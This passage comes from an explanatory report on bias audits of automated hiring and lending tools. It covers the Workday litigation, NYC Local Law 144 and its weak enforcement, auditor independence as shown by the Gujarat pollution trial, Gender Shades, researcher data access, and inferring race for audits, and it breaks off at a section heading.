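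**The California claims.** Workday argued that California law should not protect people who live and apply for jobs outside the state. Judge Lin disagreed, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under California law Workday can be liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not the employer is liable. If this reading of California law holds, applicants across the country could use it against vendors based in the state.

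This could matter a great deal if courts adopt the federal memorandum's reading of Title VII, which would weaken the race and sex claims but not directly affect the California claims. The Office also left the federal age law out of its analysis, reasoning that the Constitution does not treat age as strictly as race.

### Which audit results reach the court?

Workday publicly states that it tests its products for bias, but the plaintiffs could not get the results. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler found the results confidential because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, add that advertising the tests did not oblige Workday to disclose the results. They advise other companies to run bias tests under a lawyer's direction so that the results can stay confidential.

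The rule has a sensible purpose, since companies might test less if every result could be used against them. But it also lets a vendor reassure customers with an audit that no plaintiff can check. Judge Beeler also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to demand it from them. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it. The plaintiffs won access to Workday's reports on the race and sex of its workforce, because Workday uses the same tools to hire its staff. The EEOC now proposes to abolish such reports.

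On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify nationwide classes as well. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its filings. Workday argues that it made none of the decisions, that customers choose which features to switch on, and that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages.

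Those are serious problems for a disparate-impact claim, if Workday describes the evidence correctly. The plaintiffs cite more than 356 million applications submitted through the platform in 2024, but that figure does not show how many the AI assessed.

Workday also makes the weaker point that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. People who join a lawsuit over rejections will naturally report rejections from both groups of employers. A better test would compare the selection rates of older and younger applicants at the same employer before and after it switched the feature on.

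Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Her decision will determine who can sue together, and may depend partly on how similarly Workday's tools worked for different employers. In January she also questioned whether the plaintiffs' lawyers were capable of representing a class. The question of whether the tools discriminate is left for a later stage.

### Duties that apply before anyone sues

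A disparate-impact claim deals with harm after it has happened. Some newer laws, such as New York City's audit law, require companies to give notice, keep records or check for bias in advance.

| Place | Main duties for decision models | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Employers must not use AI with a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, and must tell employees that they use it | In force since 1 January 2026 |
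| California | Employers and their agents must not use automated systems that discriminate, and must keep the related records for four years | In force since 1 October 2025 |
| Connecticut | Employers must tell applicants and employees what a tool does and what data it uses | From 1 October 2027 |
| Colorado | Under the 2024 law, developers and users of high-risk systems must take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | First due in February 2026, then postponed to 30 June 2026 |
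| European Union | Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine training data for bias and allow for human oversight | First due on 2 August 2026; in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit |

Legislators were still revising the Colorado and EU laws in 2026, so a company covered by either should check which version now applies and from what date.

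Illinois also bans using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group. An auditor can measure how well ZIP codes predict race, but that may not show whether an employer used them "as a proxy" or for another purpose, such as estimating commuting time. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the state has postponed the rules on what a notice must contain, although employers must already give one.

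In Connecticut, an employer will not be able to defend itself by blaming the tool, but a court may consider its bias testing. California's regulations also treat testing as relevant evidence. These rules give companies a reason to disclose their audits, which partly offsets the incentive for secrecy created by the Workday ruling. Companies can still choose to test openly when they expect results that would help them in court, and ask their lawyers to run the tests when they expect bad ones.

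The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on the provider that develops a high-risk system, with separate duties for the organisation that uses it. The Act covers models for hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits, among others. It sets no maximum gap in outcomes between groups, but separate EU equality laws prohibit indirect discrimination, where a neutral practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage and is not an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A provider could therefore meet all its duties under the AI Act and still sell a model that an employer cannot lawfully use.

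## Do external audits work?

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Researchers have checked how many employers published an audit, what the auditors measured and how the city enforced the law. The results are mostly poor. But many of the faults come from how the city wrote its rules, so they are weaker evidence against external audits in general. Pollution control provides better evidence on who should pay auditors, and face analysis software on whether companies respond to bad results.

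### What New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144* (2021) bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the results on their websites. They must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

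The audit has no pass mark. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.3 has met its duties under this law, although someone could still sue it under discrimination laws.

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city's final rules narrow this to cases where the employer:

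- relies on the output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion; or
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

Suppose two employers use the same résumé-scoring tool. One gives the score 60 percent of the weight and a recruiter's opinion 40 percent, while the other weights them equally. Only the first needs an audit under the city's law. The city was under pressure to limit the law's reach. Its *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* includes an objection from Brad Schneider, a consulting executive, that the law could cover virtually any test. The narrower definition addresses that objection, but it lets an employer avoid the law by giving a score slightly less weight.

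If a tool selects people, the auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If a tool only scores people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This comparison can miss a gap among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, the impact ratio for women at the interview stage is 0.25.

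The rules include an invented example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Its impact ratio is 0.58 for white applicants and 0.33 for Asian women, and the employer in the example could keep using it. The figure for Asian women comes from only 12 people, but the rules don't require a significance test on the ratios.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use is a new violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. It adds that the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per system, per applicant or per job posting.

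The required audit also leaves out age, disability and pregnancy, so an audit that met every requirement would have given Derek Mobley no information about his age discrimination claim against Workday. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) objects that the audit does not test whether a tool works.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one position. These included audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies.

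| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% of audits |
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% of audits |
| Job or position not identifiable | 62% of audits |
| Date of first use not identifiable, although the law requires it | 86% of audits |
| Based on records of real applicants | 75% of reports |
| Based on test data | 16% of reports |

The first figure can be consistent with an earlier count by Wright and colleagues, who found that 96 percent of 386 impact ratios in 13 reports were above 0.8, since each audit contains many ratios. If each audit has 30 ratios, and each ratio has an independent 4 percent chance of falling below 0.8, then 71 percent of audits will contain at least one low ratio.

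Some of the low ratios are probably due to chance, since an audit may divide its applicants into more than a dozen groups. None of the low ratios came from comparing men and women alone. Of the sets of results with a low ratio, 41 percent included a non-white group selected at less than four-fifths of the white rate. The rest showed no clear pattern.

Using test data is a more basic fault. The city allows it when an employer has too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit. In at least one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. If 1,000 imaginary people in each group get random scores, about half of each group will score above the median and every impact ratio will be close to 1, whether or not the real tool discriminates. Another audit used test data that gave every group the same selection rate.

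Audits of real applicants can also reveal little about a particular employer. The rules let several employers share one audit of their pooled records, and pooling can hide a gap in a single job, as it did at pymetrics. Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures in different companies' reports on HireVue tools. They thought it likely that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had all published results from the same analyses. An applicant to one of these companies could not tell how much of the data came from that company, or whether the audit used the company's own threshold.

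### When applicants' race is unknown

Auditors leave people out of the calculation if their race or sex is unknown. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, and another 40 applicants did not state their race. The auditor reports an impact ratio of 0.45/0.50, or 0.90, however many of the 40 the tool selected.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could change such a result. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* people are missing, the group's selection rate must lie between:

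s/(a + x) and (s + x)/(a + x)

The lower limit is the group's selection rate if all the missing people belong to the group and the tool rejected them all. The upper limit is the rate if the tool selected them all instead. For Black applicants, the limits are 32 percent (45/140) and 61 percent (85/140). Dividing these by the white selection rate of 50 percent gives impact ratios of 0.64 and 1.21.

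| Assumption about the 40 missing people | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All are Black | 0.64 | 1.21 |
| Half are Black, as among the known applicants | 0.75 | 1.08 |
| Half are Black, and the tool treated each group as it treated the known applicants | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In the published audits that gave the number of missing people, 70 percent of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 if all the missing people came from one group. That figure falls to 28 percent if their racial mix matched that of the people who answered. Gerchick and colleagues think the first assumption is unlikely, but also doubt the second.

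Both percentages were calculated by assuming that the tool rejected every group member whose data were missing, so they measure how often the audits could not rule out an adverse impact, not how many tools have one. The range of possible ratios widens as more data are missing, even for a fair tool. If 300 of the applicants in the example had not stated their race (60 percent, about the same share as at pymetrics), the ratio could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.7.

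Much less missing data causes the same problem for small groups. In the city's example of a selection tool, 17 Native American women applied, seven passed, and the race or sex of 250 other applicants was unknown. The reported ratio is 0.79, but the formula gives a range from 0.05 to 1.84.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also publish the selection rate of the people whose race is unknown. Suppose the tool selected 18 of the 40. If all 40 were Black, the Black selection rate would be 63/140, or 45 percent, and the ratio would still be 0.90. But if the 18 were all white and the 22 whom the tool rejected were all Black, the ratio would be 0.64. Publishing this rate helps only if the auditor has some reason to rule out such an extreme split.

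### Null compliance and weak enforcement

Wright and colleagues had 155 students look at the websites of 391 employers, as if applying for jobs, to find out how many employers followed the law. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5 percent) and notices to applicants from 13 (3 percent). The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, could identify only about 20 employers in the whole city that had published an audit.

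The other 373 employers in the students' sample may not have broken the law. Some may not use such a tool, or give its score too little weight for the law to apply. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, or have posted a report where the students didn't find it. Some may have hidden a bad audit result. Outsiders cannot tell how many of these employers are breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

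Employers also have a reason not to publish an audit with a low impact ratio, which is useful evidence for the first step of a disparate-impact claim. Such a claim could cost far more than the city's fines. *New Research*, from Consumer Reports, quotes the researchers as suggesting that lawyers may therefore consider breaking Local Law 144 less risky than supplying that evidence. If so, the published audits probably look better than the unpublished ones.

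The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and in December 2025 called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

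According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the complaint line told one test caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and one in part. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to search for violations without a complaint, or to investigate all of the potential violations that the Comptroller had found. (DLA Piper is a law firm, and Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which conducts these audits. Both firms sell help with compliance, so they benefit if employers expect tougher enforcement.)

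The low number of complaints the department cites is poor evidence of compliance, because most test calls were misrouted and rejected applicants may not know that a tool scored them. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found it could do so and rarely did.

Enforcement may be getting stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by another law firm, WilmerHale, reports that the department now has a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Levine can issue subpoenas, so the department may be able to find out how much weight an employer gives to a score, which the students could not do. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

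### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Under Local Law 144, an auditor cannot have been involved in developing or using the tool, and cannot work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor, so an auditor who reports bad results may lose the client.

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, collected evidence from other fields on what makes auditors lenient. Car owners who can choose their inspectors choose lenient ones, and they are less likely to return to an emissions testing station that fails them. In a set of nearly 17,000 audits of factories and other suppliers, auditors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before.

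The best-known paid audit of a hiring tool is *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, which Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues published in 2021. Researchers at Northeastern University examined the screening models of pymetrics, which paid for the work and employed four of the paper's eight authors. The auditors inspected the source code and concluded that pymetrics, as it claimed, kept race and sex out of its models and checked each one against the four-fifths rule before an employer used it.

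The audit did not test whether the games predict how well people do a job. A check before launch also could not show who would apply for each position or how they would score. The adverse impact that Bommasani and colleagues later found in some positions does not mean that the first audit was wrong, because a model can pass the four-fifths rule on one set of people and fail it on another.

Wilson and colleagues called their method a "cooperative audit" because pymetrics helped decide what to examine. Raji and colleagues object that this compromised the auditors' independence, and that the contract restricted how much of the results they could share. But an uninvited auditor would not have seen the source code. The arrangement seems acceptable for checking whether a company's software works as described, but not for deciding which of its claims most need checking.

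In a second, worse case from 2021, HireVue commissioned an audit from the consulting firm ORCAA. ORCAA reviewed the documents for only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently test its data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a confidentiality agreement.

### The Gujarat trial

Neither case shows what would have happened if someone else had chosen and paid the auditor. A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat does show this, for pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Industrial plants in Gujarat had to have their emissions audited, and each plant ordinarily chose and paid its own auditor. The economists randomly placed about half of 473 plants in a different system, which changed four things:

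- The economists assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Technicians measured some of the emissions again to check the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), while independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a reading as legal when it was not. The plants also reduced their pollution.

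The trial is strong evidence that auditors may report falsely when their clients select and pay them, and that changing this arrangement can largely stop the false reporting. It can't show which change mattered most, because all the plants in the new system received all the changes together. A city that paid its auditors from a central fund but never checked their work might see much less improvement.

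Three differences make it hard to predict the effect on audits of decision models. The first is that Gujarat had a legal limit on emissions, so a reading was either legal or not. A New York auditor has no limit to enforce and can produce a flattering result from accurate numbers by choosing which years or employers to include. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules let an auditor leave out certain periods as long as the report discloses this. Random assignment would weaken the auditor's motive to make such choices, but the auditor could still make them.

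Hiring audits are also harder to check than pollution audits. A technician can check a pollution audit by taking another reading at the chimney. Someone checking a hiring audit can repeat the calculation, but if the vendor left out some records, the second auditor will get the same misleading answer as the first.

The Gujarat regulator knew which plants it had to audit and could punish those that exceeded the pollution limit. New York City has no list of the employers that use hiring tools, and cannot punish anyone under Local Law 144 for a low impact ratio. Honest audits probably reduced pollution in Gujarat partly because plants could be punished for what the audits found. Paying auditors centrally should make reports more honest in New York, but there is less reason to expect it to make hiring fairer.

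### Can publicity change a product?

A company may fix its product to avoid embarrassment, even if it faces no legal penalty. The clearest evidence comes from audits of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of members of African and European parliaments. All three products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, repeated the test and added two companies that the first audit had not named.

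| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Follow-up in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies named in the first audit all released new versions of their systems within seven months. In the follow-up audit, Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, did worse than any of the three, which suggests that the publicity had helped.

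The comparison is limited because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in the first round, so they may have been improving too. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs the auditors used, and might have improved more on these than on other pictures. The products are long out of date, so the figures are useful only as history. A lower error rate also did not settle whether anyone should use such software, and some companies later stopped selling face recognition to the police.

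The audit also influenced other testers. According to Raji and colleagues, the US government's regular test of face recognition products had not measured differences between demographic groups before *Gender Shades*. When the test began measuring them, it showed that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times as likely as white men to be misidentified.

Publicity does not always work. Facebook said that it would stop discriminating in job and housing advertisements, but repeated audits found that it had not. Local Law 144 also relies on publicity, but the way it publicizes results is unlikely to embarrass employers. *Gender Shades* compared three companies on the same test, whereas New York's employers each post their own report in their own format, sometimes in an obscure part of a website. Some have replaced one year's results with the next year's at the same web address.

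### What would a better system need?

Raji and colleagues compared audits in fields such as finance, food and medical devices, and used the evidence to propose a system for auditing algorithms. The table shows their main proposals alongside New York's law.

| | Proposal | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | A professional body trains and accredits auditors, and an oversight board can discipline them | Anyone who meets the test of independence can be an auditor |
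| Choice and payment | A regulator or accreditation body chooses the auditor, or a central fund pays | The employer or vendor can do both |
| Access | Vetted auditors have a right to the data and systems they need | No right of access |
| Incident reporting | A national system collects reports of harm and helps to decide what to audit | People can complain to the city |
| After the audit | Auditors file every result in a register, and audits continue after launch | The employer posts a summary and repeats the audit each year |

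Some researchers prefer accreditation to a government licence, because licensing tends to reduce the supply of auditors, and studies of other professions disagree about whether it improves quality. The case for training auditors is stronger. In one study, food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed on how to apply the health code 60 percent of the time, and in a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent.

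Incident reports could direct auditors to the worst problems, as they do for drugs and medical devices. But some people complain less readily than others. Residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods, for instance, are less likely to report bad street conditions. Rejected job applicants also can't tell from a single rejection whether the tool is biased. Incident reports are therefore better suited to finding visible failures, such as a wrongly stopped benefit payment, than gaps in selection rates.

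The proposals would require fairly little after an audit finds a problem. A register would stop companies from hiding bad audits and help regulators choose their cases, but it would not require anyone to repair a model. Gerchick and colleagues would go further by requiring employers to register a compliant audit before using a tool. That would solve most of the null compliance problem, provided the law also defined covered tools by what they do rather than by how much weight employers say they give them.

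### Audit-washing, and what auditors and companies reply

Audit-washing means using an audit to make a product seem safer or fairer than the audit has shown. Clearview AI, a face recognition company, advertised its product as "100% accurate across all demographic groups", based on a method it attributed to the ACLU. The claim did not address the company's main legal problem, the source of its photographs. One vendor audited under Local Law 144 wrote that the audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

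Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) warn in *Who Audits the Auditors?* that, without clear standards, outsiders cannot easily verify claims that a product has been audited, and that such claims may make harm worse. A poor audit can be worse than none if it persuades an employer to stop looking for problems, though nobody has measured how often this happens.

Many auditors share these complaints but blame the rules. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors said they struggled to get the data they needed and worried that vague rules would let dishonest competitors pick favourable data. Data is hard to get partly because the law places its duties on employers, while the vendor usually holds the model and its training data.

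Companies often object to the **cost** of audits. Raji and colleagues cite an estimate that American public companies spend an average of $2.2 million each to comply with financial reporting rules, and they accept that broad audits of algorithms could be expensive for new firms. New York reduces the cost by letting employers share an audit, but shared audits are the least informative about any one employer. As a reasonable compromise, the vendor could pay into a central fund for one audit of the tool, which would report results separately for each large employer and job. The vendor already has the records, so the extra calculations would cost little.

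Secrecy is a weaker objection to external audits. Every audit system that Raji and colleagues examined in other fields gives auditors some access to confidential information. In the US government's test of face recognition, companies let the testers run their models through an interface without handing the models over. The experiments on levels of access showed that an auditor can measure a gap in selection rates from a model's outputs alone.

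Companies have reason to fear publishing audits, since a bad result can lead to a lawsuit. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has promised to protect employers that publish an audit under a local law. Such protection would encourage honesty but could deprive rejected applicants of their best evidence. Financial regulation has a middle course, in which the board that inspects American accounting firms keeps certain defects private if the firm corrects them within 12 months and publishes them if it does not. A similar rule for hiring tools would give companies a reason to fix defects quickly, though applicants rejected during those months might never learn why.

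Auditors' biggest problem is **unclear standards**. While building software to automate the audits, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) found problems with the law's data requirements, demographic categories and metrics (*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*). *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Lange and colleagues, 2024) proposes explicit criteria, modelled on financial auditing, that an auditor would have to use to reach a stated conclusion.

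More detailed rules are not always better, because auditors may treat them as a checklist. A precise formula does not guarantee consistent results either. The law defines an impact ratio by comparing each group's rate with the highest group's rate, so the ratio can never be more than 1. But 54 percent of the published audits contained a ratio above 1, mostly because one auditing firm combined its data in a way that sometimes compared groups with one that did not have the highest rate.

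## What data must be shared, and on what terms?

To compare approval rates by race, an auditor needs only each applicant's race and the decision on their application. Answering most other questions requires more data, and the organisation that holds it may have no duty to share it.

| Data | What an auditor can't find out without it |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Which inputs act as proxies, and whether people with similar records got similar scores |
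| Score | Whether a score means the same risk in each group, and how close people were to the threshold |
| Final decision | Whether staff followed the model |
| Later outcome | Error rates and calibration |
| Group membership | Whether any group did worse |
| Model version and threshold | Which model produced a gap, and whether a repair worked |
| A lasting ID for each person | Whether the same person met refusal everywhere |

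In the pymetrics study, Bommasani and colleagues had scores, model identifiers and an anonymous ID for each applicant, which let them detect systemic rejection. They had no data on hiring decisions. Suppose a model recommends 50 of 100 white applicants and 35 of 100 Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.70. The ratio for hiring would be 1.00 if recruiters then hired ten people from each group, but 0.40 if they hired ten white and four Black applicants. The screening data would be identical in both cases. The researchers also couldn't see how pymetrics had developed its models, so they couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory alternative existed.

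### Who decides on access?

Auditors can get data in four main ways, which give control to different people.

| Arrangement | Who decides on access | Who may publish | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reporting by law, as for US mortgages | Legislators and regulators, for everyone at once | Anyone | Borrowers' privacy, by removing or blurring details |
| A negotiated agreement, as with pymetrics | The company | The researchers, after the company has reviewed the draft | Applicants' identities and the company's confidential information |
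| A legal right for vetted researchers, as in the EU's Digital Services Act | A regulator | The researchers, who must make their results free to read | Personal and confidential data, through security conditions |
| A secure facility or data trust | Its managers or trustees | The researchers, after staff have checked the results | Individual records, which stay inside |

### Mortgage data that anyone can download

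The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) requires American mortgage lenders to report individual applications, including those they refuse. These records cover the outcome, the type of loan and the borrower's characteristics, according to MyChesCo's *New Mortgage Data Release Expands Public Access*. Users once had to ask each lender for its file. They can now download all the files from one website, according to Orrick's *CFPB announces 2025 HMDA mortgage lending data now available* (2026). The FFIEC (2026), a council of US financial regulators, reports that the national data for 2025 cover 4,782 institutions.

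If Calder Credit made mortgages, anyone could use public data to calculate its approval rates by race. But the public file leaves out credit scores, and the register doesn't record what happens to borrowers after the decision. If Calder said the people it refused had worse credit, an outsider could not check this from the public data. Mortgage disclosure is therefore useful for finding lenders that deserve a closer look, but much less useful for explaining a gap in approval rates.

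### The pymetrics contract

The pymetrics researchers published their data agreement as an appendix. The company could not veto publication, but it could review a draft for 30 days and require the researchers to delete confidential information that was marked as such and not publicly known. It could ask for up to 30 more days to file a patent application. If the draft contained negative findings, the company could start fixing the problem and have the publication mention its efforts.

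Those terms protect the company's secrets without letting it suppress a bad result. The terms for the data are stricter. The researchers could use the data only for the agreed project and could not pass it to anyone else. Their access ran until 31 December 2025, and they had to delete the data within 24 hours of the end of the agreement's term. Other researchers therefore can't rerun the analysis on the same records without a new agreement with the company.

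Either side could also end the contract on 30 days' notice, and the university would then have had to stop using the data. The right to publish would have remained in force, so pymetrics could not have blocked findings the team already had, but it could have prevented further ones by ending the contract.

The main weakness of any such contract is that the company can refuse to sign. Companies that expect bad results have the most reason to refuse, so the ones researchers study may be better than average. Companies can also end voluntary access. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that Twitter withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, a year later. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data or recording race. They ask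 legislators to consider making access compulsory, and suggest that agencies use their existing investigative powers to obtain vendors' records.

### A right of access, still mostly on paper

The Digital Services Act offers a model for compulsory access. Article 40 lets researchers request data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU. Researchers can ask a platform directly for data that is already public on its site, but they must apply to a national regulator for internal data. The regulator in the country where the platform is based decides, and for most platforms that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.

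Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions. Researchers must:

- belong to a research organisation;
- be independent of commercial interests;
- disclose their funding;
- show that they can keep the data secure and confidential;
- request only data that is necessary and proportionate;
- study systemic risks in the EU or measures against them;
- commit to publishing their results free of charge.

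If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the platform can then ask for changes or go to mediation, and the regulator can later withdraw access.

DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on the day the application portal opened in October 2025. The team learned the following February that its application had failed on five of seven points. Among other things, it had not given enough proof of its independence or data security. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had still approved none by mid-September, according to notes on a conference talk by Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

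These delays may be temporary, since the Commission can punish platforms that refuse to cooperate. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million in a case that included access to public data (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). But the record so far shows that a legal right is of little use if few applicants can meet its conditions.

A similar law for hiring software would need some changes. The threshold would have to be lower, because pymetrics assessed only 3.4 million people in four years. Article 40 also requires a separate application for each platform, which would make it hard to study whether several vendors reject the same people. And it gives only research organisations access to internal data, which would exclude most journalists, although journalists produced the COMPAS and Amsterdam investigations.

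### Secure facilities and data trusts

In a secure facility, researchers analyse records on the facility's own computers and can't take copies away. Staff check each table before releasing it, and may remove counts so small that they could identify someone. The EU's rules on Article 40 provide for secure processing spaces of this kind, as RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* describes.

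In a data trust, trustees control data from several organisations and decide who may use it and for what purpose. Suppose Calder and four competitors send their decisions to a trust, and all five use the same method to turn an applicant's details into a coded ID. The trust can then count the people whom all five lenders refused. No lender could do this from its own files, and none has to show its customers' records to a competitor.

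However, a trust gathers sensitive records in one place, so a single leak would expose them all. It also needs funding, and if the lenders pay for it and appoint the trustees, they may keep much of the control that the trust should take from them.

A less demanding option is for the auditor to send its program to the organization that holds the data. Lighthouse did this with Amsterdam, which ran the tests and returned only totals. The auditor then has to trust that the data holder ran the program correctly on complete records.

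### When nobody recorded race

Many companies don't know their applicants' race. American lenders, for example, generally aren't allowed to ask about it for consumer loans other than mortgages. An auditor has three ways to make up for the missing data.

The most direct way to get demographic data is to **ask people**, preferably after the decision and with a promise not to show their answers to the staff who decide. pymetrics asked applicants on a screen at the end of its games, but only 40.2 percent stated their race. With that many answers missing, the true impact ratio could be almost any value.

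A **trusted third party**, such as a statistics office, may already hold the information. Calder would send the office a list of applicants and decisions. The office would match the list to its own records and return only the approval rate for each group. This keeps race out of Calder's files, but the office needs legal authority to link the two sets of records.

The third option is to **infer race** from surname and address. The usual method applies Bayes' rule:

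P(Black | surname, area) = P(Black | surname) × P(area | Black) / (sum of the same product for every group)

Suppose a city has only Black and white residents, and 40 percent of people named Carver are Black. As in the earlier Calder example, 80 percent of Black people and 20 percent of white people live in the east. For a Carver in the east, the product is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for Black and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for white, so the probability that this person is Black is 0.32/(0.32 + 0.12), or 73 percent. For a Carver in the west, the probability is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.48), or 14 percent.

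The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and area are unrelated. Even if that is true, an auditor who labelled every eastern Carver as Black would be wrong about 27 percent of them. Auditors can infer sex from first names in a similar way, but they will make the same kind of error with names that both sexes use.

### How wrong guesses change the gap

Errors in inferred race can make a gap look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people from this city apply to Calder, and the auditor knows only their addresses. The auditor could count everyone in the east as Black and everyone in the west as white. Or the auditor could use weights, counting each eastern applicant as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one, and the reverse in the west.

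| How Calder decides | True gap in approval rates | Gap if the auditor labels everyone by area | Gap if the auditor uses weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the west and nobody in the east | 60 points | 100 points | 60 points |
| Approves 60% of white and 40% of Black applicants in both areas | 20 points | 12 points | 7 points |

In the first row, the address determines both the decision and the guess about race. Labelling by area counts the 200 Black applicants in the west as white and the 200 white applicants in the east as Black, so it exaggerates the gap. Weighting gives the right answer because Black and white applicants in the same area have the same chance of approval.

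In the second row, Calder treats Black and white neighbours differently. Both methods understate the gap because they mix the two groups together, and weighting understates it more. This is the more worrying case, because weighting hides most of the gap when the lender discriminates by race itself.

The auditor can't tell from Calder's files alone which row applies. The auditor could ask a random sample of applicants in each area for their race and compare approval rates by race within each area. A few hundred answers would also show how often the inferred labels are wrong.

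### The privacy objection and the EU's answer

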